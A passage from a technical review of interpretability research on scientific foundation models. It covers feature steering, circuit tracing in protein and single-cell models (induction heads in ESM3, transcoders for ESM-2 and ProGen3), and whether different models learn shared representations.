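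*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) comes closest to a laboratory check. It also uses a trained network to score most of its designs, but one of its datasets contains measurements for all 160,000 (20⁴) combinations of amino acids at four positions of a protein. Researchers can look up the measured fitness of any design that changes only those positions, without making the protein. Comparing circuits with difference vectors on that dataset would allow the designs to be scored without a trained network.

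### Direction, dose and side effects

The fifth assumption holds best for the direction of an effect. Amplifying a storm feature strengthens the storm and suppressing it weakens the storm. Adding and subtracting the averaged vortex vector also had opposite effects. However, the zinc-finger feature detects zinc fingers almost perfectly but is useless for producing them.

The right steering strength is much harder to predict. If f_normal is zero, Gu and Last's α = 1.5 multiplies a feature by the same factor as MacMillan and Ouellette's γ = 0.5. That setting made Ida grow out of control when applied to the cyclone feature, while the convection feature gave its best forecast of the same storm at 2.5. The two forecasts differed in length and in the area steered, but a safe strength for one feature is clearly a poor predictor of a safe strength for another.

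Researchers often deal with this by trying many strengths and reporting the best. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) tests 40 strengths on a model of protein regions with no fixed shape. It discards any strength at which the sequences become too repetitive, with an average entropy below 3.08 bits, and keeps the best score among the rest. Steering is the baseline in that paper, so choosing its best strength makes the comparison harder for the competing method. When steering is the method being evaluated, the same choice exaggerates its benefit, as it did for the convection feature's 51 percent figure.

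Side effects are common in language models too. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that vectors for switching a model's output language work well in some settings, but strong or badly placed steering can change the meaning, break the formatting or make the text incoherent. Rescaled features do not always outperform simple baselines in language models, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can.

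Scientific models differ mainly in how easily people notice the damage from steering. Anyone can see that a paragraph has turned into nonsense, and a meteorologist can check whether a storm's wind and pressure are in balance. But a protein sequence that will no longer fold looks like any other string of letters, and a predictor trained on natural proteins may still give it a high score.

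## Circuits in protein and gene-expression models

Circuit analysis tries to find which components a model needs for a task and how they work together. It tests the sixth assumption, that small circuits explain behaviour. Most of the circuits traced in scientific models are in protein models, and a few are in single-cell models.

### Attribution patching and faithfulness

To find a circuit, researchers start with pairs of inputs. One input, s, is an example of the task. The other, ŝ, is a counterfactual, a similar input that lacks the information needed to answer correctly. To measure how much a component matters, researchers run the model on s but replace that component's activation with the one it had on ŝ. If the right answer becomes less likely, the component was carrying something the answer depends on.

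Doing this for each component takes a separate run every time, and ESM3 has 1,152 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component's activation is a on s and â on ŝ, and L is the log probability of the right answer, then

effect ≈ (â − a) · ∂L/∂a.

A single backward pass gives this gradient for every component. The estimate goes wrong where the output levels off. Suppose an output equals the smaller of a and 1, and the swap moves a from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. At 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2.

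Researchers then keep the highest-ranked components as a candidate circuit and give all the others their counterfactual activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (L_circuit − L_replaced) / (L_full − L_replaced),

where L_replaced is the log probability after replacing every component. If the log probabilities are −0.2 for the full model, −3.0 with everything replaced and −0.6 for the circuit, then

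F = (−0.6 + 3.0) / (−0.2 + 3.0) = 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86.

In this example, the circuit scores 0.86 even though the probability of the right answer falls from 82 to 55 percent. It would score only 0.65 if the same formula used probabilities instead of their logarithms.

Faithfulness is also an average over a dataset, and the model may not process every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed two tasks that language models solve by different mechanisms, and found that existing methods can merge the mechanisms into a single circuit.

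### Repeats in ESM3 and ESM C

Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, because evolution sometimes duplicates part of a gene. Mutations then make the two copies drift apart. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, an ICML paper, hid one amino acid in one of the copies and traced how ESM3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM C (600 million) recover it from the other copy. They used three versions of the task:

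- Synthetic repeats are two identical copies of a random segment, 10 to 30 amino acids long, inside a random sequence of 200.
- Identical repeats come from natural proteins.
- Approximate repeats also come from natural proteins, but up to half of the positions differ between the copies. The hidden amino acid is the same in both copies and sits next to a position that differs.

Both models were right at least 99 percent of the time on the first two tasks. On approximate repeats, ESM3 scored 79.0 percent and ESM C 79.7 percent. When the copies also differed by insertions or deletions, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and Pomerants and colleagues left those proteins out. They searched for circuits only in sequences that the models handled well.

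They made the counterfactual by replacing each amino acid in the other copy with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another during evolution. The altered copy has similar chemistry but no longer contains the answer.

A circuit had to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 to be accepted. In ESM3, this took about 14 percent of the components for synthetic and identical repeats and about 17 percent for approximate ones. In ESM C, it took between 20 and 25 percent for all three tasks. In both models, the circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact ones, while the circuits for exact repeats only partly worked on approximate ones. The models therefore seem to have one core mechanism, with extra parts for mutated copies.

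The 17 percent in ESM3 consists of about 158 of the 1,152 attention heads and nearly all of the MLPs. About 3 percent of the neurons in each MLP layer were enough to keep most of the circuit's performance, compared with 7 percent in ESM C.

The search selects neurons less consistently than heads. Pomerants and colleagues ran it five times on different samples of proteins. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any of ESM3's five circuits, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons.

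From these parts they reconstructed a mechanism with three stages:

1. In the early layers, relative-position heads attend to places at a fixed distance, such as three positions to the left, and so collect information about the neighbours of the hidden amino acid. Neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of similar ones.
2. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy and copy the amino acid there. Neurons that respond to repeats tend to work against the right answer.
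3. In the last layers, MLPs adjust the final probabilities, with a small contribution from heads that favour particular amino acids.

Two kinds of evidence support this order. Importance scores for the connections in ESM3 show that the input has little direct effect on the induction heads and that these heads strongly affect the output. The logit lens shows that induction heads are the first group to favour the right amino acid. The lens alone would be weak evidence, because drift between layers could hide an earlier contribution.

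The mechanism also helps explain the models' mistakes. On repeats of at most ten amino acids with 25 to 50 percent substitutions, ESM3 was right only 45 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for repeats longer than 25 amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues took identical repeats and gradually mutated one copy. The importance of the induction heads dropped sharply at around 30 to 40 percent substitutions for repeats of length 10, at about 70 percent for length 20, and at 75 to 80 percent for length 30. The induction heads become much less important under much the same conditions in which accuracy falls, although this test used only 40 proteins per length.

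### What language models and protein models share

Induction heads are among the best-known findings about language models. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that such circuits recur across language models of different kinds and sizes.

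ESM3 and ESM C solve the repeat task in much the same way, with two differences that follow from fill-in-the-blank training. The hidden position has no amino acid to look up, so the models have to match it by its neighbours. And since the models see the whole protein, their induction heads can copy in either direction between repeats.

Relative-position heads and neurons that respond to repetition also have counterparts in language models. In ESM3's circuit, 99 of the 149 stable heads were relative-position heads and only 7 were induction heads. In ESM C's circuit, 62 of the 102 stable heads were relative-position heads and 12 were induction heads. Pomerants and colleagues grouped the heads by clustering them on measures designed mostly around patterns they had already noticed, and they acknowledge that this could have hidden other kinds of behaviour.

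The remaining heads, 43 in ESM3 and 28 in ESM C, favour particular amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues consider these heads specific to proteins, along with neurons that respond to amino acids that often replace each other, such as isoleucine and valine. These neurons could help the model match two copies of a repeat that are no longer identical. Conventional repeat-finding programs use BLOSUM62 scores for the same purpose.

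The counterfactuals also came from BLOSUM62, so they might have biased the search towards such neurons. Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search with counterfactuals made by shuffling the other copy instead. This recovered 83 percent of the selected neurons and 73.5 percent of those matched to biological groups, so most of the result does not depend on BLOSUM62.

It is debatable how much protein models differ from language models here. Induction in language models can also copy meaning instead of exact words, so the two may use much the same algorithm and differ only in which tokens they treat as similar.

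ESM3's circuit includes neurons for glycine and proline, amino acids that tend to break up helices, while ESM C's circuit has no such neurons. ESM3's training on structure as well as sequence may explain this difference, but ESM3 is also more than twice as large. The late MLPs in both models favour the right answer, but ESM3's last MLP seems to lower the model's confidence in it, while ESM C's MLPs keep raising that confidence through the final layer.

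### A default that looks like knowledge

Cells start nearly every protein with methionine, though they often remove it later. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters and six layers, predicts methionine when the first amino acid is hidden. The model made this prediction for 57 of 63 test sequences, including random ones. The six exceptions all consisted of one repeated amino acid. The model also predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid.

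The main component is head 8 in the last layer. It attends almost entirely to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every sequence, and writes a signal for methionine into the hidden position. Because the start token is always present, it can't by itself limit this signal to the first position. The head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, sets that limit, and earlier heads help build the query.

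An experiment with two heads shows how much the circuit's parts depend on each other. The model still predicted methionine in 50 percent of cases with only a layer-1 head kept, and in 5 percent with only the last-layer head kept. Adding the two heads' separately computed outputs gave 15 percent, while letting the layer-1 head feed into the last-layer head gave 100 percent. Ranking heads by their separate effects would therefore badly underestimate the last-layer head.

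The circuit that researchers find also depends on the positions at which they remove components. When Jedryszek and Crook removed components only at the hidden position, two attention heads formed the core of the circuit. When they removed components at every position, the most common minimal circuit had three early MLPs and the last layer's attention. The early MLPs prepare the start token, and the first experiment did not remove them at that position.

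The isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model did. But it also predicted methionine at 41 percent of positions inside the protein, where the full model never did, because other circuits normally outweigh it there. They can also outweigh it at the first position. When a chain of nine or ten alanines followed the hidden amino acid, the full model predicted alanine more strongly than methionine.

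A faithfulness score measured only at the first position would be above 1 for this circuit and would not show that the circuit needs competitors to limit its effect. The model is also wrong about proteins that start with another amino acid because the circuit supplies a default for that position, which is usually right, even when the protein is an exception.

### Transcoders in place of MLPs

In a circuit made of attention heads and MLPs, the parts are large, and one MLP may do many unrelated things. Transcoders break the MLPs into smaller units. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, so it can replace the MLP while the model runs.

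A per-layer transcoder handles each MLP separately. If aₖ is the list of active features in layer k, its estimate of the MLP's output is

ŷₖ = Wₖaₖ + bₖ.

A cross-layer transcoder also uses the features from all earlier layers:

ŷₖ = W₁→ₖa₁ + W₂→ₖa₂ + … + Wₖ→ₖaₖ + bₖ.

Suppose layer 2 detects a motif that affects the MLP outputs in layers 3 to 6. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for the motif in each of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that writes to all of them. This makes circuits shorter, but a cross-layer transcoder for a model with n layers needs n(n + 1)/2 decoder matrices. A six-layer model needs 21 matrices, and the largest ESM C, with 80 layers, would need 3,240.

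Tsui and colleagues used circuits to design proteins. Their method, ProtoMech, uses a cross-layer transcoder for the smallest ESM-2 model. The transcoder has 3,200 features per layer, 16 of which are active at each position. It has about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the ESM-2 model.

Tsui and colleagues first tested protein family recognition. A logistic regression on the output of ESM-2's last MLP had an average F1 of 0.92. The average fell to 0.82 when the cross-layer transcoder supplied that output, and to 0.50 when per-layer transcoders did. They then ranked the features by their effect on the classifier and added them 32 at a time. The resulting circuits had an average F1 of 0.73 with about 150 features, or 0.8 percent of the total.

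On a second test, predicting how well mutant proteins work, the cross-layer transcoder had a much smaller advantage over the per-layer transcoders. The rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.50 for ESM-2, 0.41 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.38 for the per-layer ones. Circuits of about 167 features reached 0.38.

The search stopped once it reached its target of 70 percent of the original score, so the 79 percent that the family circuits kept is partly a result of that rule. A higher target would have given larger circuits.

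A more serious qualification is that Tsui and colleagues replaced only the MLPs and kept the attention outputs fixed at the values the original ESM-2 had computed. Those outputs already depend on the original MLPs, because attention in layer 5, for example, reads a state to which the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 have all contributed. The circuit therefore receives as input much of what it was supposed to compute itself.

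Performance fell substantially when the model recomputed attention from the transcoder's output, because small errors in one layer grew in the next. The circuit therefore describes what the MLPs add after attention is computed, and it cannot run as a small model on its own.

Most of the features in the circuits are in the last layers. To test how much the earlier layers contribute, researchers could build a circuit from last-layer features alone, with the same fixed attention. If its F1 were also close to 0.73, the paths through earlier layers would explain little of the result.

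On families where ESM-2 scored poorly, with an average F1 of 0.39, the circuits averaged 0.43. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. But selecting cases where one noisy score is low tends to make any other score look better by comparison. And if a circuit does outperform the model, it is not faithful, because it is doing something the model does not do.

The circuits that Tsui and colleagues describe in detail look biologically sensible. In a kinase, a layer-1 feature for arginine feeds a layer-3 feature for HRD, a three-letter motif in the enzyme's active site. Two layer-5 features mark where the enzyme binds ATP, its source of phosphate. They chose these examples partly because they are well annotated in databases, and interpreted them by hand.

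They also compared natural and mutated versions of GB1, a small antibody-binding domain. Replacing an important tryptophan switched off two features that detect that amino acid and weakened a third that detects contacts in the protein's core. The tryptophan features would switch off whether or not the mutation harmed the protein, so the third feature is more informative.

### The extension to ProGen3

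In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) applied the method, now called ProGenMech, to the 112-million-parameter ProGen3, which can fill in gaps in a protein as well as continue it. ProGen3 has a group of smaller networks, called experts, in place of each MLP. The transcoder treats each group as one unit, so its circuits cannot show what each expert did.

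In the main test, ProGen3 received the first 80 percent of a natural protein and generated the rest. The original model scored the generated part by its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. ProGen3's own sequences scored 2.00, compared with 2.50 for those from the cross-layer transcoder and 2.57 for those from per-layer transcoders. Sequences from circuits of about 719 features scored 2.54.

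Tsui and colleagues convert the difference into a recovery rate, e^(2.00 − 2.50), or about 60 percent. On this scale, even sequences of uniformly random amino acids could "recover" up to 37 percent, because they would score at least ln 20, or about 3.0. The per-layer transcoders recovered 57 percent, so the cross-layer version has only a small advantage.

The cross-layer transcoder had no advantage in gap-filling, where it scored 2.89, compared with 2.87 for the per-layer transcoders and 2.91 for ProGen3 itself. ProGen3 is so poor at this task that a circuit has little behaviour to reproduce. When Tsui and colleagues tried to steer the ProGen3 circuits that predict mutation effects, the scores of the resulting sequences did not measurably change.

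As in the ESM-2 study, attention outputs came from the original model. During generation, the transcoder also received ProGen3's true activations from the preceding step, so errors could not build up along the sequence. The table compares the circuits from both studies with those for repeats.

| Model | Task | Circuit | Full model | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | approximate repeats | 17% of heads and MLPs | faithfulness 1 | at least 0.85 |
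| ESM-2, 8 million | protein families | 150 features (0.8%) | F1 0.92 | 0.73 |
| ESM-2, 8 million | effects of mutations | 167 features (0.9%) | correlation 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ProGen3, 112 million | writing the end of a protein | 719 features (under 2%) | negative log-likelihood 2.00 | 2.54 |
| ProGen3, 112 million | effects of mutations | 256 features (0.6%) | correlation 0.29 | 0.23 |

The percentages for the transcoder circuits can't be compared directly with the much larger one for the repeat circuit. The transcoder circuits consist of features, which are far smaller than the MLPs in the repeat circuit, and they leave out attention, which does the copying in the repeat task.

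### Single-cell circuits

In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) trained per-layer transcoders on a version of cell2sentence built on the language model Pythia. The model reads a cell as a text list of gene names ordered by activity.

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67. This gives a respectable faithfulness score of 0.79, but the increase in loss from 2.48 to 4.63 also means that the typical probability of the right token fell from about 8 percent to 1 percent.

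They then traced how the model recognised one heart cell as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels. VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all genes associated with such cells, contributed strongly to the circuit. This is a sensible way to classify a cell, but it only requires information about which genes are typical of which cell type, not about which genes regulate which.

The text format also caused problems because Pythia's vocabulary splits gene names into fragments. Many features responded to a fragment, such as "OL" in GOLGA4 and GOLPH3. Of 20 randomly chosen features, 7 consistently matched a gene or gene family.

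Kendiukhov (2026) ran a much larger study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*. He removed sparse-autoencoder features from Geneformer and scGPT one at a time and recorded how the features in all later layers changed. The resulting circuit links each removed feature to the later features that changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation.

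Removing 120 features from Geneformer revealed 52,116 edges, or more than 400 per feature. These edges reached about a third of the features in the later layers. A graph this dense does not fit the idea that small circuits explain behaviour. An effect that is large in standard deviations can also be tiny in absolute terms if it is consistent.

In about 80 percent of the edges, removing the first feature weakened the second, which means the first normally supports the second. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, although the usual term would be excitatory.

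Many of the edges may involve no computation. The residual stream carries a feature's direction forward, so removing the feature also weakens any later feature that reads from a similar direction. This could explain edges between features with nearly the same label, such as DNA metabolism in layers 5, 6 and 10. Holding the outputs of the blocks between two features fixed would show which edges remain without further processing.

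In one of several checks of the edges against biology, Kendiukhov found that 52.9 percent of edges with labels at both ends joined features that shared at least one database term. He considers this far above chance, but some pairs shared more than a hundred terms, so a single shared term is an easy test to pass. With a dictionary trained on more tissues, the figure rose to 68.8 percent for leukaemia cells and 68.5 percent for cells from healthy tissues. The figure therefore seems to depend more on the dictionary than on what the model computes for a given cell.

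Some chains of edges resemble textbook biology. In one, a feature for DNA damage in the first layer leads to a similar one in layer 5 and then to a feature for cell division in layer 17. Real cells also detect damage before they halt division. The method only measures effects on later layers, so every edge it finds must run from an earlier layer to a later one. Kendiukhov nevertheless takes the direction of 300 edges from DNA damage or repair to the cell cycle as confirmation that the layers follow the biological order. A fairer test would compare the number of edges from damage to division with the number from division to damage.

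The most demanding check used gene-silencing measurements from leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov used the ten leading genes of each feature to turn the edges into predictions about gene pairs, then compared 282,250 pairs with the measurements. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4 percent of the time, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the changes was 0.038. For 36 of 599 silenced genes (6 percent), the predicted targets were significantly enriched among the genes that responded, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

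Even the 56.4 percent agreement may be no better than chance. If 80 percent of the predictions and 60 percent of the measured changes were decreases, unrelated predictions would match the measurements 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control which, consistent with his earlier results on attention and single features.

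A circuit can describe a model accurately and still describe the cell poorly. The edges show what happens inside Geneformer when a feature is removed, so if Geneformer learned only co-expression, even a perfect circuit would contain only co-expression.

### Genomes, weather and time series

There seems to be no published circuit for a genomic foundation model. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) compares the scores that such models give to different DNA sequences, but it does not trace components. For the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of the letters A and T in the sequence. The model also scored one regulatory element higher in the wrong position than in the right one. It probably never learned where this element belongs, so a circuit for its response to A and T would be a better first target.

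Weather and time-series models have had little circuit analysis comparable to the work on protein models. The closest experiment on GraphCast is Gu and Last's preliminary test of one possible connection, between a mesh feature and a vorticity feature. Mishra's ablations of Chronos measured how features affect the forecast, but not how they affect one another. Chronos would suit the repeat task well because it reads a series as tokens and many series contain repeats. Researchers could give it two copies of a random pattern, alter the first, and check whether induction heads carry the change into the forecast. GraphCast has no attention heads, so it would need a different method.

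## Whether different models learn the same representations

The seventh assumption, which researchers call universality, is that different networks generally learn the same things. For example, induction heads appear in both language models and protein models, and three weather models with different architectures all correct large patterns before small ones. If universality holds, researchers can study one model and apply the result to others.

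Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same representations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes Olah and colleagues' 2020 description of how it would affect interpretability research. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and recognise its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers stopped changing them.

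The strong form of the assumption is that two models contain the same features and circuits. The weak form is only that their activations have similar geometry, so inputs that are close together in one model are close together in the other. Barez and colleagues instead distinguish shared algorithms from shared representations. Similar geometry does not guarantee similar circuits. Two protein models may both place all kinases close together, one because it detects a motif in the active site and the other because it detects general family resemblance.

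### Measuring similarity between models

Researchers compare two models' representations by giving both models the same inputs and checking whether the inputs relate to one another in similar ways in each. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because the vectors can differ in length (Geneformer's have 1,152 entries and scGPT's have 512), and even vectors of equal length can use different axes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Wiliński and colleagues used to compare layers, is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other.

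A few large clusters can dominate a CKA score. Suppose two models both separate alcohols from oils but arrange the molecules within each group at random. Their CKA will be high, even though the two groups are the only structure they share. A variant called CKNNA counts a pair of inputs only if the second is among the k nearest neighbours of the first in both models, so it would be close to zero here.

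Neither measure shows whether one model knows more than the other. Information imbalance does. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in model f and looks up that neighbour's rank in model g:

Δ(f→g) = (2/N) × (average rank in g),

where N is the number of inputs. The result is near 0 if neighbours in f are also neighbours in g, and near 1 if their ranks in g are random. If f records the latitude and longitude of weather stations and g records only latitude, Δ(f→g) is small, because stations that are close on the map have similar latitudes. Δ(g→f) is large, because two stations at the same latitude may be on opposite sides of the world.

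### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 59 models. Some read molecules as text strings, some take the 3D coordinates of atoms, and others work on protein sequences or structures. For most of the analysis, Edamadaka and colleagues fed the models 50,000 structures from each dataset, averaged the last hidden layer over atoms or tokens, and computed CKNNA with k = 25.

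Models with the same kind of input had strongly aligned representations. Alignment between string models and coordinate models was weaker, but still stronger than between the best-matched pairs of language and vision models in earlier work. The molecules in this test were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string already contained most of the information in the coordinates. Alignment between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as between the best-matched string and coordinate models for small molecules. The 49-model workshop version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter* also reports strong alignment among protein models and only modest alignment across input types for molecules and materials.

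The protein result needs a control that the study lacks, because its random baselines are for coordinate models. Take two untrained protein models that each give amino acid a a random vector eₐ of length 1. If pᵢₐ is the fraction of protein i that consists of amino acid a, the inner product of the averaged vectors for proteins i and j is

Σₐ Σ_b pᵢₐ pⱼ_b (eₐ·e_b) ≈ Σₐ pᵢₐ pⱼₐ,

since random vectors in a wide network are nearly at right angles. The right-hand side depends only on the proteins, so two unrelated untrained models would agree almost perfectly before their first layer. Composition could therefore account for some of the agreement among sequence models.

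It could not explain agreement with a model that takes only a protein's structure as input. But two of the study's four structure models, ESM3 and ProstT5, are also included as sequence models, so some of the sequence–structure pairs compare a network with itself.

For materials, training data shaped the representations more than architecture did. eSEN models trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on different data. Models with lower energy prediction errors were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that models converge on a common representation of physical reality. But they measured the errors on OMat24, which was part of UMA's training data, so training on OMat24 could both lower a model's error and make it resemble UMA. Larger EquiformerV2 models were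 more similar to UMA than smaller ones trained on the same data, which is better evidence of convergence.

A model can perform well without the common representation, though. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that MACE-OFF would transfer poorly to other molecules, and it does worse than the Orb V3 models on a more varied benchmark.

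On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the pattern reversed. The models' representations clustered by architecture, and information imbalance showed that nearly all of the models represented almost the same information. They also predicted energies poorly, so agreement between models can mean that they lack the same information. If an interpretability finding recurs in several models on unfamiliar inputs, their shared architecture may be the reason.

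### Language models compared directly with scientific models

Edamadaka and colleagues also included three general language models. When given molecules as strings, these models produced representations that agreed strongly with those of chemical string models, but when given atomic coordinates as text, they produced representations that were close to noise. Strings that share many characters may have similar representations in any network, so an untrained string model would be a useful baseline here too.

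Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, compared four language models with protein models of the same architectures, using 1,000 texts and 1,000 proteins. They approximated the attention score from position i to position j as

a(i − j) + b(kⱼ) + c(qᵢ),

where a depends on the distance between the positions, b on the content at position j and c on the content at position i. For each head, they divided the variance of a by the variance of b to measure how much it relied on position compared with content.

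This ratio varied more across inputs in three of the four protein models than in their language counterparts. For example, its variance was 1.26 in ProtBERT and 0.49 in BERT. XLNet showed the opposite pattern, which Hart and colleagues attribute to its unusual training on reordered text. They suggest that a vocabulary of only twenty amino acids forces attention to be more flexible, but they had no way to test this.

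The approximation also cannot express that the content at i matches the content at j, because it is a sum of separate terms. Induction heads depend on such matches. The comparison therefore measures a real difference in how heads divide their attention, but it can barely detect induction heads, the best-known mechanism that language and protein models share.

A second experiment put a classifier on every layer of ESM-2 and stopped running the model as soon as one classifier was confident enough. In earlier work on language models, stopping early saved computation but reduced accuracy. In ESM-2, it raised the score for predicting enzyme function by 2.85 points over the last layer while running about 12.5 percent fewer layers, but it brought no meaningful gain for secondary structure. The last layer is therefore often not the best one for predicting protein function. This is also a reason for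 caution about the 59-model comparison, which used only last layers.

### Dictionaries for single-cell models

Sparse dictionaries test the strong form more directly because they provide individual features to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* trained them on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. All three models encoded biological signals as well as technical ones, which come from how a laboratory processed the cells, but the encoding differed with the models' training and architecture. An earlier version of the study, on scGPT and scFoundation, found many features that captured cell types across several datasets, but these features often didn't represent a type in a single way. So even one model may use different features for the same cell type in data from different laboratories.

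*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* applied the same method to two of these models and found database labels for 52.4 percent of Geneformer's features but only 31.0 percent of scGPT's. Differences between the dictionaries, rather than the models, may explain most of that gap. The Geneformer dictionaries were trained on activations from leukaemia cells and had 4,608 features per layer, while the scGPT dictionaries used immune, kidney and lung cells and had 2,048. Running both models on the same cells would remove one of these differences.

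The study also found that only 2 to 3 percent of Geneformer's features matched a feature in the next layer. Geneformer may rebuild its features at every layer, or separately trained dictionaries may fail to find the same features even where the model has them. Training two dictionaries on the same layer would distinguish between these explanations.

### Training the same dictionary twice

For language models, researchers train two dictionaries from different random starting weights, or seeds, on the same activations and pair up their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of some feature in the other dictionary. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a scientific foundation model.

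In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across random seeds. TopK dictionaries, the kind used for Geneformer and scGPT, depended more on the seed than the older kind with a sparsity penalty. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that recurred fell as the dictionary grew, from 92 percent with 512 features to 87 percent with 4,096 and 55 percent with 32,768.

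Two dictionaries can capture the same structure even when their features don't match. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional space for a group of related motifs. One dictionary might cover the space with features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another includes a feature along (1, 1, 1). That feature's cosine similarity with each of the first three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is too low to count as a match even though all four lie in the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in language models. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually, but they came from low-dimensional spaces that did recur.

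The closest evidence from proteins concerns different kinds of dictionary. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained two kinds, each with 20,480 features, on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and on the smallest ESM-2. In the large model, both kinds matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, though not necessarily the same 233. In the small model, they matched 72 and 95. Simon and Zou had matched 143 of 433 concepts in the same small model, so the count depends on how researchers build and score the dictionary. The gap between the model sizes is also a reason for caution about circuits, because several of the best-studied ones come from the smallest ESM-2.

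Models with similar features may not share the same mechanisms either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small language models trained from different seeds. At least 98 percent of dictionary features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, but predictions about the causal effects of individual components transferred poorly between models.

### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five ways in which two models can have "the same" circuit. The circuits can perform the same function, develop at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Only the shared function is strictly necessary. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a claim about "layer 4, head 2" cannot extend to another model.

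To test the idea, Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of the language model Pythia, with nine seeds of each. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but their layer varied between seeds. The curves of attention strength over training correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the similar timing of emergence is better evidence than the correlations. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

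The table applies the axes to two findings about scientific models: the extension of induction heads from language models to ESM3 and ESM C, and Kendiukhov's comparison of feature circuits in Geneformer and scGPT.

| Axis | Induction heads: language models and protein models | Feature circuits: Geneformer and scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Function | same: copy from an earlier or matching occurrence | weak match: effect sizes correlate at 0.10 |
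| Development | not tested in protein models | not tested |
| Position | middle layers in the protein models | different: the most widely connected features are in layer 0 of Geneformer and layer 4 of scGPT |
| Relations | similar: other heads supply information about neighbours | mixed: many shared links, different hubs |
| Configuration | not tested | not tested |

The case for shared induction heads is based on their function and relations, which matter most for explaining behaviour. The evidence is narrower than it looks because ESM3 and ESM C were trained on overlapping data. Pomerants and colleagues repeated their circuit search on different samples of proteins, which shows that the search is stable but not that a retrained ESM3 would develop the same circuit.

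In the single-cell comparison, Kendiukhov found that the two models' circuits share 1,142 links between biological categories, when about 107 would be expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these links are between categories that overlap by definition, such as cholesterol synthesis and sterol synthesis. Any two models that group related genes would share those links. Excluding pairs of categories with genes in common would make the test stricter.

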